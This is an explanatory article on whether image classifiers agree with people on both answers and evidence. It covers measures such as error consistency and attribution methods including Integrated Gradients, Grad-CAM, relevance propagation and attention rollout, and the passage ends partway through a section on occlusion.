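# Output alignment and feature alignment in image classifiers: do the influential pixels match what people consider relevant?

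## What is the difference between agreeing on the answer and agreeing on the evidence?

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "streetcar", "zebra" or "malignant lesion". Developers train it on images that people have labelled, then judge it by how often its answers match the labels on new images. This test checks only the answers, and a classifier can give the right answer because of parts of the image that no expert would consult. For example, it can identify a snowmobile by the rider's helmet. Researchers who compare classifiers with people therefore look at both the answer and the evidence behind it.

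### From pixels to an answer

In mathematical terms a classifier is a function. Its input is a list of pixel values: a colour photograph 224 pixels wide and 224 high, with three colour values per pixel, amounts to 150,528 numbers. Its output is one raw score for each class, the logit. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities p that add up to one:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

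With three classes and logits of 3, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and the predicted class is the one with the largest. The classifier computes its output from the image through many additions and multiplications, and training adjusts the constants in these operations until the labelled classes get high probabilities. Ordinary training does not constrain which pixels produce those probabilities.

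Output alignment is the agreement between a classifier's predicted classes and human experts' judgements of the same images. Feature alignment is the agreement between the parts or properties of an image that drive the prediction and those that people consider relevant to the class. These terms are convenient but not standard. *Explanation Alignment* (Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan, 2024) uses "explanation alignment" for agreement on the evidence, averaged over a whole set of images, and "human feature alignment" means much the same thing. For agreement on answers, *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (Xu, Bikakis and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "error alignment". It classes this as a form of behavioural alignment, in contrast to representational alignment, which compares internal states, such as a network's activations and a brain scan. "Human-aligned" on its own could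 mean any of these.

Measuring feature alignment requires a record of the evidence used by the classifier and by people. For the classifier, an attribution method gives each pixel or region a number for its influence on a chosen class score. These numbers form an attribution map, also called a saliency map or heat map. For people, a human importance map records which pixels they treat as relevant. The simplest kind is a yes-or-no mask, such as a box that an annotator drew around the object.

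An attribution map can be wrong. Its faithfulness is how accurately it shows what the classifier used, and its plausibility is how right it looks to people. If a network recognises dogs by the grass around them, a map that highlights the dog's face is plausible but unfaithful. A faithful map would highlight the grass and look like a mistake. Comparing maps with human masks therefore measures feature alignment only to the extent that the maps are faithful. For this reason, Boggust, Hoover and colleagues (2022), in *Shared Interest*, score the overlap between maps and human annotations separately from the maps' faithfulness, which they leave to other research.

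### Four combinations of answer and evidence

An image classifier can rely on relevant or irrelevant evidence whether its answer is right or wrong. Boggust and colleagues found all four combinations in one standard network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They used an attribution method called LIME to identify the influential patches of each photograph, then compared those patches with the box around the labelled object.

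| | Influence on what people consider relevant | Influence elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | "Trailer truck", with nearly every pixel in the truck's box influential | "Snowmobile", from a helmet |
| Wrong answer | A moped classed as "motor scooter" | A moped classed as "church", from a church in the background |

Testing only a classifier's answers doesn't reveal when it reaches a right answer from irrelevant evidence. Most people on snowmobiles wear helmets, so a classifier that uses helmets to identify snowmobiles will score well until it is shown a helmet without a snowmobile. By contrast, when the classifier labels a moped as a motor scooter, its evidence is sound, and the fault is at least partly in a label that many people would dispute. The photograph with the church also has a labelling problem, since it contains two objects but has only one label.

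The table simplifies the eight patterns that Boggust and colleagues distinguish. The influential region often covers only part of the object (a tractor's tyre) or the object together with its surroundings (a streetcar and its tracks). People may also be unsure where the relevant area ends. When a dermatologist reviewed a skin cancer classifier's maps, some spread beyond the pigmented edge of the lesion. The dermatologist found these interesting and not obviously wrong, since cancerous cells can lie past that edge, but wanted to discard the classifier after seeing how many of its answers depended on skin far from the lesion or on objects in the picture.

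### How to measure agreement on the answer

The usual measure of output alignment is accuracy, the share of test images on which the predicted class matches the expert's label. This measure assumes the label is correct. Where experts disagree, how often they agree with each other is a better benchmark, which researchers call the noise ceiling. If two pathologists agree on 85% of slides, a classifier that agrees with either of them on 85% does as well as a colleague would. Much higher agreement with one pathologist would reflect that pathologist's habits more than the disease.

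Agreement among people varies with the task, so each study has to measure it. For *VisAlign*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2023) asked 134 crowd workers per image to identify animals in cropped, blurred or darkened pictures. The workers' agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.80, where 1 is complete agreement. These were members of the public naming zebras and gorillas, so the figure cannot be used as an estimate of agreement among radiologists.

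Accuracy also ignores which images a classifier gets wrong. Two observers may each fail on one image in ten and never on the same one. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed error consistency to capture this. The calculation needs two observers (people or programs) who have classified the same images. One counts the share of images on which they were both right or both wrong, c_obs, and works out the share that chance alone would produce in independent observers with accuracies p_1 and p_2:

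c_exp = p_1 p_2 + (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)

Error consistency is then Cohen's kappa, an older statistic for agreement between raters:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

A value of 1 means the two always succeed and fail together, 0 means they overlap only as much as expected by chance, and a negative value means they overlap less than that.

Two observers who are each 90% accurate would be right or wrong together on 82% of images by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). If they are actually right or wrong together on 94%, kappa is (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.67.

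| Out of 1,000 images | Observed | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 870 | 810 |
| Only observer A right | 30 | 90 |
| Only observer B right | 30 | 90 |
| Both wrong | 70 | 10 |

Of the 94% agreement, 82 points would be expected by chance because both observers are highly accurate. The excess is clearest in the last row, where the observers share 70 errors and chance would give 10. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) offers a more intuitive reading of kappa. When two observers are equally accurate, kappa equals the share of responses that one would have to copy from the other, responding independently on the rest, to produce the overlap. Here observer B behaves as if copying A on two images out of three.

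That reading fails when the accuracies differ. On silhouettes, Geirhos and colleagues report an average accuracy of 0.75 for people and 0.54 for networks. Two observers with those accuracies can be both right or both wrong on at most 79% of images, which caps kappa at about 0.56 even if their methods are similar. If only one observer makes errors, kappa is zero, and if neither does, it is undefined. Kappa estimates are also noisy. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval still spanned about 0.2 at 400 images. They advise at least 1,000 trials per observer and an accuracy near 75%, with 90% as the upper limit, so the observers in the worked example are at the edge of the useful range.

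In an early study, Geirhos and colleagues tested convolutional neural networks, which pass small learned filters across the image, on pictures that combine the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. Kappa averaged 0.331 between people and was 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a widely used network. It was 0.711 between ResNet-50 and the brain-inspired CORnet-S, although their designs are quite different. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) attributes part of the low human-network figure to differences in accuracy. Klein and colleagues recalculated a later comparison of 52 networks with confidence intervals. The gap between people and networks held up, but most of the ranking among the networks did not, because every network's interval overlapped with its neighbours'. On the harder images of *LAION-C* (2025),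 a test set for networks trained on data from across the web, kappa between models and people ranged from 0.15 to 0.45.

The newest figures come from *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026), which tested 45 models, including recent commercial ones, on silhouettes. Thirty-four were more accurate than the human observers. Thirty of those had lower error consistency with people than people have with each other, at a median of 78% of the human level. The other four, led by Claude Opus 4.6, reached or passed that level in the point estimates. Athreya and Malladi conclude that accuracy and human-like error are different properties. That seems right, but their test had only 80 images, a small fraction of what Klein and colleagues recommend. Surpassing people in accuracy also lowers a model's kappa somewhat by itself, although the four models show that a model can still reach the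 human level.

### Which wrong answer, and when to give none

Error consistency measures whether two observers get the same images wrong, regardless of what they answer. Xu and colleagues object that this makes a system that mistakes bears for cats look the same as one that mistakes bears for books, and they propose two further measures.

Misclassification agreement keeps only the images that both observers got wrong and asks how often they chose the same wrong class, again with a correction for chance:

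MA = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of joint errors with identical answers, and p_e is the share expected by chance, given how often each observer uses each wrong class. Suppose the observers gave the same wrong answer on 49 of the 70 joint errors in the worked example, and each spread its errors evenly over the same four classes. Then p_o is 0.7, p_e is 0.25, and misclassification agreement is 0.6. Xu and colleagues compare this with marking a multiple-choice exam, where two students who keep choosing the same wrong option probably share a misunderstanding, or the question is misleading.

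Class-level error similarity compares two observers' errors by class rather than image by image. For each true class, it uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence to measure how far apart the observers' distributions of wrong answers are (for example, one observer might call 60% of misclassified bears cats and 30% dogs). A weighted sum over the classes gives a distance D, with more weight for classes that produced more errors, and the similarity is 1 / (1 + D). The calculation needs only a table of true against predicted classes for each observer, so it also works for old studies that published no individual answers. However, two observers can make the same kinds of errors on average and still misclassify different images.

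All these measures assume that the classifier should give an answer. People shown a black rectangle decline to guess, but a standard classifier still names a class. *VisAlign* adds abstention as an eleventh possible answer alongside ten mammals. Its 900 images fall into three groups: clear photographs that a model must classify; images it must decline, such as a truck, a donkey, a drawing or an animal that is half elephant and half zebra; and uncertain images, which are cropped or corrupted to varying degrees. For uncertain images, the model's probabilities should match the distribution of crowd workers' answers. If 60% recognise a tiger and 40% give up, a well-aligned model should assign 60% to tiger and 40% to abstention.

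Lee and colleagues measure the gap with the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common. They chose it partly because it should reflect how a model spreads probability over wrong classes. Under the standard definition, it does so only where people disagree; where everyone gives one answer, the distance depends only on the probability the model gives that answer. One network they tested was DenseNet, with a simple rule for abstaining when its probabilities were spread out. Its average distance was 0.094 on plain photographs of the ten mammals and 0.813 on objects outside the list. They had trained it only on clear photographs of the ten classes, so the poor second figure is not very surprising, but an ordinary accuracy test would not have shown it.

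They also score final decisions. On an image that calls for an answer, a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a mistake loses c points, where the user sets c. If c is 900, the size of the test set, a single mistake outweighs all the model's correct answers.

### Why the answers leave the evidence open

None of these measures identifies the features behind an answer. Geirhos and colleagues draw an analogy to Quicksort and Mergesort, which sort a list in different ways but return the same result for every input, so nobody can tell from the output which one ran. Similar errors are therefore a necessary but not sufficient condition for a shared strategy.

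Suppose that every test image contains two features, a and b, and that a rule based on a gives the same class as a rule based on b on every image. A classifier that follows a and a classifier that follows b then give identical answers. Accuracy, error consistency, misclassification agreement and class-level error similarity are all computed from those answers, so they are the same for both classifiers. A larger test set does not help as long as the two rules still agree on every image. Even if a classifier agreed perfectly with the experts, including on their errors, its answers would not show which feature it follows.

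The conclusion is narrow because the premise is strict. If a and b are equally accurate but fail on different images, accuracy cannot separate the two classifiers, but error consistency can, as Geirhos and colleagues designed it to do. A new set of images in which a and b point to different classes will also separate them, but somebody has to suspect b before they can build such a set. *VisAlign* contains one for backgrounds, with animals in places where people seldom see them. DenseNet's distance from the human answers rose from 0.094 to 0.258 on these images. Lee and colleagues made them with an image generator, so an artificial look may account for some of the rise.

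Bang and colleagues illustrated the problem with MNIST, a standard collection of white-on-black handwritten digits. They added a coloured five-by-five-pixel square to the top left corner of every image. In one version of the data, the colour encoded the digit (red for 0, orange for 1, and so on), and in the other it was random. They trained the same small network on each version. The network trained with random colours had to learn the shape of the digit, while the one trained with informative colours could use the shape, the square or both.

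To find the evidence, they computed how strongly the class score responds to a slight change in each pixel, then located the most influential pixel.

| | Trained with random colours | Trained with informative colours |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, colour encodes the digit | 0.981 | 0.996 |
| Accuracy, colour random | 0.981 | 0.461 |
| Most influential pixel on the digit | 69.9% | 4.8% |
| Most influential pixel on the square | 0% | 93.7% |

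On test images with informative colours, the network that had learned the square was ahead by a point and a half, and a developer with nothing but that test would have picked it. Randomising the colour cut its accuracy by more than half. This fall, and not the map, is what proves that the network depended on the square, since Bang and colleagues changed the colour rule and left the digits alone. The maps pointed to the same conclusion, and the low figure for the digit appeared on the original test images, before anyone had randomised a colour. The only human input was a mask of the digit. (The figures for the square come from the images with random colours.)

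With random colours, accuracy was still 0.461, far above the 0.1 expected from a network that used only colour, so the shape of the digit must also have contributed. The position of the single most influential pixel doesn't show this, because it leaves out the influence of every other pixel.

For the network that had to use the digit, the most influential pixel lay off the digit in about three images out of ten, although nothing else in the picture carried any information about the class. This may be partly because the mask covers only the white strokes, and blank spots can matter as much as strokes. Ink in the gaps on the left of a 3 would turn it into an 8, so a method that measures response to small changes can rank a spot there highest. Noise in the map may also contribute, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations. Either way, 69.9% means little except in comparison with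 the 4.8% for a network that differs only in the colours of its training images.

The same ambiguity arises without a planted clue. Bang and colleagues trained three copies of one network to detect smiles in photographs of celebrities, and the copies reached 93%, 92% and 93% accuracy. With Grad-CAM, another attribution method, the most influential point lay on the mouth in 84% of photographs for one copy, 0.2% for another and 39% for the third. For the copy with 0.2%, the point lay on the nose in 54% of photographs. Whether that counts as a mismatch depends on the mask, because people also recognize a smile from the cheeks and eyes. All three copies score above 99% against a mask of the facial skin.

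## How is a pixel's influence calculated from inside the network?

Bang and colleagues located the most influential pixel with the plain gradient in the digit experiment and with Grad-CAM in the smile experiment. Both methods work from inside the network, using its activations (the numbers each layer passes to the next) and its derivatives (the rates at which one of those numbers changes with another). Such methods are fast, but they don't all measure the same thing, so two of them can give different maps of one prediction even when both are calculated correctly.

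### Sensitivity to small changes

In a linear classifier, the score of a class is a weighted sum of the pixel values, and the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but close to any particular image a linear function approximates it. The weights of that function are the derivatives of the class score S_c with respect to the pixels:

w_i = ∂S_c / ∂x_i

One backward pass through the network, the same calculation that developers use in training, yields all of these derivatives. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) turned them into a map by dropping the signs and, for colour images, keeping the largest of the three colour values at each pixel. The map shows, for each pixel, how much the score would change if that pixel changed very slightly.

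A pixel's contribution to the score differs from the score's sensitivity to that pixel. If a linear classifier gives a pixel a weight of 5 and the pixel's value is 0, the score is sensitive to the pixel, but the pixel adds nothing to it. Multiplying the gradient by the pixel value, a method called gradient times input, gives each pixel's exact contribution to a linear score (apart from any constant term). In a deep network the result is only an approximation, and it depends on how the image is encoded. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that if black is encoded as 0, the method will never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier correctly recognises the ball. They also warn that the multiplication can copy edges from the photograph into the map, making it look sharper than the gradient alone.

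Plain gradient maps are speckled. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the derivatives fluctuate over tiny distances, and they tested this by moving from one image to another so similar that people could not tell them apart. The classification stayed correct throughout, while the derivatives at a single pixel changed considerably. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the image n times and averages the gradient maps M_c:

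SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) Σ M_c(x + noise)

SmoothGrad's map shows the average sensitivity over many noisy copies of an image. *SmoothGrad* reports that noise with a standard deviation of 10 to 20% of the pixel range worked well, and that using more than about 50 copies made little visible difference. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes some of the remaining speckle to SmoothGrad itself, because the added noise pushes some pixels outside the range of valid values.

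Smilkov and colleagues had no record of what the network used, so they judged the improvement from smoothing by eye, on 200 images, which provides evidence of plausibility. They acknowledge that scattered pixels might be central to the network's decision, and in that case smoothing would hide part of what the network used.

### When the score has stopped rising

A class score often levels off once the evidence is strong, and there the gradient fails completely. Consider a network with a single input pixel:

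f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU, a standard component of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. Suppose a network uses ReLU to compute a score from a single pixel x, and the score rises steadily from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays there. At x = 2 the score is 1, and only the pixel could have raised it. But the curve is flat at that point, so the gradient is 0, and so is gradient times input. SmoothGrad doesn't help much, because on a pixel range of 0 to 2 its recommended noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.4, which rarely brings x below 1.

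Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use this example to motivate Integrated Gradients. Their method starts from a baseline x′, a reference input that stands for the absence of evidence (usually a black image), and moves in a straight line to the actual image x. It averages each pixel's gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the pixel's total change:

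IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i dα

In the example, the baseline is 0 and the image is 2, so the path consists of the points 2α. The gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying this average by the change in input, 2, gives 1, which is the whole rise in the score.

This agreement follows from a property of Integrated Gradients called completeness, which means that the attributions of all pixels add up to the difference between the image's score and the baseline's score.

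Σ_i IG_i(x) = F(x) − F(x′)

Software approximates the integral with a sum over a finite number of points, and completeness can also be used to check that approximation. In the one-pixel example, five evenly spaced points give 0.8 and 25 give 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to bring the total within 5% of the difference in scores, and they advise adding more if it isn't close enough.

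Completeness fixes the total credit but not how it is divided among the inputs. Suppose the score is the smaller of two inputs, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Integrated Gradients credits the first input with the entire score of 1, because it is the smaller one all along the path. Shapley values, which average over the orders in which the inputs could be added, give each input half. Both divisions are complete, and Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between them somewhat subjective. They also argue that Integrated Gradients is the only method of its type that treats interchangeable inputs alike. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. They give four other lists of requirements, each satisfied only by Integrated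 Gradients within a class of attribution methods.

The map depends on the baseline. With a black baseline, the factor x_i − x′_i is 0 at every black pixel, so the black ball is missing from this map too. A white baseline would leave out the white background instead. Integrated Gradients therefore measures how much each pixel contributed to the change in the network's output from one particular reference image.

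### Grad-CAM

All the methods so far trace influence back to individual pixels. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) stops at the last convolutional layer, where the network has combined edges and colours into larger parts but still preserves information about position. This layer outputs a stack of grids, or channels, one for each learned filter. In VGG, an older standard network, each grid has 14 × 14 cells.

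The calculation has two steps. First, Grad-CAM takes the derivative of the class logit y^c with respect to every cell of channel A^k and averages over the Z cells, which gives the channel a weight:

α_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂y^c / ∂A^k_ij

Then it adds up the channels in proportion to their weights and sets negative totals to 0:

map = ReLU(Σ_k α_k A^k)

Suppose a photograph shows a cat on the left and a dog on the right, and the layer has just two channels:

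| | Left (cat) | Right (dog) |
|---|---|---|
| Channel 1, active on whiskers | 2 | 0 |
| Channel 2, active on floppy ears | 0 | 3 |
| Map for "cat", weights 0.5 and −0.4 | 1.0 | 0 (from −1.2) |
| Map for "dog", weights −0.3 and 0.6 | 0 (from −0.6) | 1.8 |

The map shows where the image contains features that raise the chosen class's score. Selvaraju and colleagues added the final ReLU because maps without it sometimes spread beyond the object. The ReLU also hides evidence against the class. To show that evidence, they reverse the sign of the gradients, so that the map marks regions whose removal would make the network more confident.

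Using one weight per channel is a simplification, since whiskers might count for more in one place than in another. It is harmless in networks that average each channel over the grid and then apply a single linear layer, as ResNet-50 does. In those networks, the weighted sum before the ReLU divides the logit exactly among the grid cells, apart from a constant. The coarse grid is a more general problem. Software enlarges the 14 × 14 map to the size of the photograph, so each cell covers about 16 × 16 pixels. Neighbouring features such as a nose and a mouth can end up in adjacent cells, which is a reason to treat the result for the smile detectors with some caution.

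### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, approach the problem as bookkeeping. They start with the class score and divide it among the neurons of the layer below, then divide each neuron's share among its own inputs, and continue down to the pixels. Their conservation rule requires every layer's shares to add up to the same total:

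f(x) = Σ R (last hidden layer) = … = Σ R (pixels)

To divide a neuron's share, one needs to know what each input brought to it. If input i has activation x_i and its connection to neuron j has weight w_ij, it contributes z_ij = x_i w_ij. The neuron's sum is z_j, and the basic rule divides its relevance R_j in proportion:

R_i←j = (z_ij / z_j) × R_j

An input's relevance is the sum of the relevance it receives from all the neurons it feeds into. A positive value counts as evidence for the class and a negative one as evidence against it.

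The basic rule becomes unstable when z_j is close to 0, because the ratio can then be enormous. Bach and colleagues offer two ways round this. One adds a small constant ε to the denominator, which absorbs some of the relevance. The other handles positive and negative contributions separately and gives them weights α and β that add up to 1. For a neuron with a relevance of 2 and two inputs that contributed 3 and −1, the rules give:

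| Rule | Input that contributed 3 | Input that contributed −1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| ε = 2 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| α = 1, β = 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| α = 2, β = −1 | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| α = β = ½ | 1 | 1 | 2 |

In the last row, the input that pulled the neuron's value down gets as much credit as the one that pushed it up, yet the total is still correct. Bach and colleagues stress that conservation is a weak guarantee, because many ways of dividing the score satisfy it, including meaningless ones. Practitioners also mix the rules. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* uses the ε rule for the final classification layer and an α-β rule for the convolutional layers. Because the rules vary, the term "relevance propagation" alone doesn't identify which map a study computed.

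Sundararajan and colleagues object that relevance propagation can give different maps for two networks that return the same output for every input. Their example is this pair:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, f and g both return 1. If the constants get no share, relevance propagation assigns 1.5 to x₁ and −0.5 to x₂ for f, but 2 and −1 for g. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero assigns 1.5 and −0.5 for both. Relevance propagation's different results for f and g are a defect for someone who wants to know how the output depends on the pixels, but someone who wants to know how a particular network arrived at its output may expect different calculations to have different explanations.

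### Choices that change the map

After choosing a method, a researcher still has to decide which number to explain. A class's logit and its probability can give different maps, because the probability also depends on the logits of the other classes. A pixel that raises all the logits equally has a positive gradient for each logit but no effect on any probability. With the logits 3, 1 and 0 from the earlier example, a pixel that only lowers the second logit has no effect on the first logit, but it raises the first probability by about 0.1 for each unit of change.

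Simonyan and colleagues preferred logits for this reason when they generated images to represent a class, since a program can increase a class's probability just by lowering the logits of other classes. Grad-CAM also uses the logit, and *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* removes the softmax layer before applying relevance propagation. Sundararajan and colleagues instead define the output as a number between 0 and 1. A probability is reasonable for explaining why the network chose one class over another. But it flattens near 1, so a confident prediction has small gradients, which is the saturation problem again.

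A map can be calculated for a class that the network did not predict. Selvaraju and colleagues imperceptibly altered a photograph of a dog and a cat so that VGG gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "boxer" about 10⁻²⁰. The Grad-CAM map for "boxer" still highlighted the dog. A map for the correct class can therefore look sensible even when that class played no part in the answer. Finding the evidence that led to a mistake requires a map for the class the network predicted.

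Some methods barely respond to the choice of class. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals as it works backward through the network, produces nearly identical maps for "cat" and "dog" in a photograph of both. Selvaraju and colleagues showed 43 online workers maps of photographs with two labelled objects and asked which object each map depicted. The workers were right 44% of the time with guided backpropagation, and 61% when the researchers multiplied it by the Grad-CAM map. A map that looks the same for every class may still outline the objects well, but it cannot show which object the network used as evidence for which class.

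Whether to keep the sign of a pixel's influence depends on the images. In handwritten digits, the strokes are always white, so a positive gradient has a consistent meaning. In photographs, a dark ball on a bright background and a bright ball on a dark one produce opposite signs, and Smilkov and colleagues found absolute values clearer. But discarding the sign can hide a pattern. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a network that grades eye disease in diabetics, the rims of the lesions received positive values and their interiors negative ones. With absolute values, the whole lesion would appear influential, and a comparison with a doctor's outline would count all of it as a match.

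Grad-CAM separates classes less well when researchers apply it to earlier layers. Extreme values also affect the displayed map. A few pixels often have gradients far above the rest, and unless software caps them (Smilkov and colleagues use the 99th percentile), the map can be almost entirely black.

### Why attention is not influence

Many current classifiers are vision transformers, which process images differently from convolutional networks. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, for example 196 squares of 16 × 16 pixels, and turns each into a list of numbers called a token. It adds one more, the class token, from which the final layer reads the answer. In every layer, each token computes a set of attention weights over all the tokens and takes in a mixture of their contents:

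A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d), O = AV

Q, K and V (queries, keys and values) are three different transformations of the tokens, and d is a scaling constant. Each row of A sums to 1. Several of these operations, called heads, run in parallel. A skip connection then adds their output to the token's previous content before further processing.

The class token's row of A assigns a weight to each patch, but these weights alone don't measure how much each patch influences the prediction. They only set how much of each value goes into the mixture, so a patch with a large weight and a value near zero contributes almost nothing. They also have no sign and don't refer to a particular class. Above the first layer, each token also contains information from other patches. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) adds that different attention patterns can produce nearly the same prediction.

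In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) measured how closely attention weights matched each word's influence in a small language model trained to predict whether a verb should be singular or plural. They blanked out each word in turn and recorded the effect on the probability of the right answer. The rank correlation between these effects and the attention weights was 0.69 in the first of six layers but between −0.11 and 0.29 in the others.

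Their alternative, attention rollout, traces the mixing back to the input. It averages the heads and gives the skip connection half the weight, then multiplies the matrices of all the layers:

A′ = 0.5 A + 0.5 I, rollout = A′_L × … × A′_2 × A′_1

In a network with two layers and two patches, for example, patch 2's token might attend only to patch 1's token in the first layer, while the class token attends only to itself. In the second layer, the class token attends only to patch 2's token. Raw attention in the last layer then assigns all the influence to patch 2. Rollout assigns 0.25 to each patch and 0.5 to the class token, because half of what patch 2's token held after the first layer came from patch 1.

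In the verb experiment, rollout's correlation with the blanking effects reached 0.71 in the last layer, against 0.29 for raw attention. On a second language model, which classified the sentiment of film reviews, neither method correlated well with the input gradient in the last layer (0.13 and 0.09). Both experiments used text, so they are better evidence against raw attention than for rollout on images.

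Rollout fixes the mixing problem, but it still ignores the values and the layers between the attention steps, and it gives the same map for every class. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) defends rollout as closely reflecting how the network routes information, without using gradients. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) is more careful, and uses words like "influence" only for the flow that rollout defines, not for what happens to the network's internal states.

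### Relevance and gradients in transformers

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, adapted relevance propagation to transformers. The original rules don't conserve total relevance when two computed matrices are multiplied, as in attention. They do conserve it at skip connections, but the individual shares can become very large. For example, if two branches carry 22,026 and −22,025, which sum to 1, the basic rule assigns them those same values as relevance. Chefer and colleagues rescale the two shares so that neither exceeds the relevance being divided.

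Chefer and colleagues then multiply each attention weight's relevance by the gradient of the class score with respect to that weight. They set negative products to 0, average over the heads, and use the result in place of A in a rollout-like product. The class token's row of that product is the map, which depends on the chosen class because both the relevance and the gradient do. In a follow-up paper, they simplified the method by using the attention weight itself in place of its relevance, which gives a gradient-weighted rollout. AttnLRP, which *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) includes in its comparison of transformers and convolutional networks, tracks relevance more closely by dividing it between attention weights and values, and then between queries and keys.

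*LeGrad* (Bousselham, Boggust et al., 2024) uses only the gradient. At each layer, it averages the tokens and feeds the average to the final classifier to get a provisional class score. It then computes how this score changes with each attention weight in that layer and sets negative values to 0. Averaging over heads and receiving tokens gives one number per patch, and averaging over layers gives the map. The map shows where a little more attention to a patch would have raised the class score. The provisional scores are open to doubt, because the network never applies its classifier to the intermediate layers when it makes a real prediction.

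LeGrad also works for vision-language models, which learn from pictures and their captions. A model such as CLIP turns an image and a text into two lists of numbers and scores how well they match. To use it as a classifier, one writes a prompt for each class, such as "a photo of a zebra", and picks the one that best matches the image. LeGrad uses the matching score in place of the logit, so rewording the prompt can change the map. SigLIP, a related model, collects information from the patches in a separate attention step at the end, and LeGrad differentiates with respect to that step instead.

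Bousselham and colleagues compared eight methods on CLIP-type models, partly by how well the thresholded maps matched outlines of the labelled object. LeGrad's overlap was 58.7%, against 47.5% for gradient-weighted rollout, 44.5% for Grad-CAM and 40.6% for plain rollout. LeGrad's advantage was smaller when they hid image regions in order of importance and measured the drop in accuracy. On that test it did about as well as TextSpan, a method that compares internal features with the text, and better than the rest.

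The overlap figures are a poor reason to choose LeGrad for measuring feature alignment, because a map that covers the object scores well whether or not the network used the object. If researchers choose the method with the highest overlap and then use it to test whether a classifier relies on the object, their results will be biased towards finding that it does.

### Methods in current use

Two recent variants recombine techniques that were available by 2021. *GMAR* (2025) uses gradients to weight each attention head in a rollout. *Decision-Aware Attention Propagation for Vision Transformer Explainability* (2026) argues that existing class-specific methods do not necessarily follow the path that attention takes through the layers, and it tries to combine class specificity with tracking that path.

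Applied studies mostly still use the older methods. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, describes a typical set of methods for transformers: last-layer attention, rollout, several gradient-weighted versions including GMAR, and Grad-CAM. To apply Grad-CAM to a transformer, researchers put the patch tokens back into their grid and treat each position in a token's list of numbers as a channel. *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging* (2025) uses this version of Grad-CAM and gradient-weighted rollout.

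*An interpretable vision transformer framework for automated brain tumor classification* (2026) calls Grad-CAM the most widely used method of its kind in medical imaging, but uses plain rollout and reports that the maps fall on the tumour. Plain rollout ignores the class, so these maps cannot show that the tumour was evidence for one diagnosis over another. *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026) applies both plain and gradient-weighted rollout to photographs of 200 bird species. It argues that the plain version remains informative because each photograph contains one labelled bird. That holds for telling the bird from the background, but finding which part of the bird separates two species requires the class-specific, gradient-weighted map.

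Fewer methods suit vision-language models that write their answers. *AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to such a model and found large false peaks at the last two image patches, possibly because each token in these models can attend only to earlier ones. Gradients of the answer's score avoid this fault, but like every method described here, they require access to the network's weights or internal states. Companies don't usually provide this access to the leading commercial models, so outsiders can only change the image and observe how the answer changes.

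## How is a pixel's influence measured by removing it?

A direct way to test whether a classifier uses part of an image is to remove that part and measure how the class score changes. Removing a pixel means replacing it with something else, so the result depends on the replacement. It also depends on which pixels are removed together.

### Covering one region at a time

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, moved a grey square across photographs and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. This method is called occlusion. The influence of a region R is the score of the image x minus the score of the same image with R covered:

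influence(R) = f(x) − f(x with R covered)

Zeiler and Fergus wanted to know whether their network located the object or relied on its surroundings. In a photograph of a Pomeranian, covering the dog's face with a square sharply lowered the probability of "pomeranian". If a ball in the picture was still visible, the prediction became "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the strongest channel in the last convolutional layer responded to text on the car, but covering a wheel lowered the class probability more than covering the text did. The strongest activation in a network therefore doesn't reliably show what the prediction depends on.

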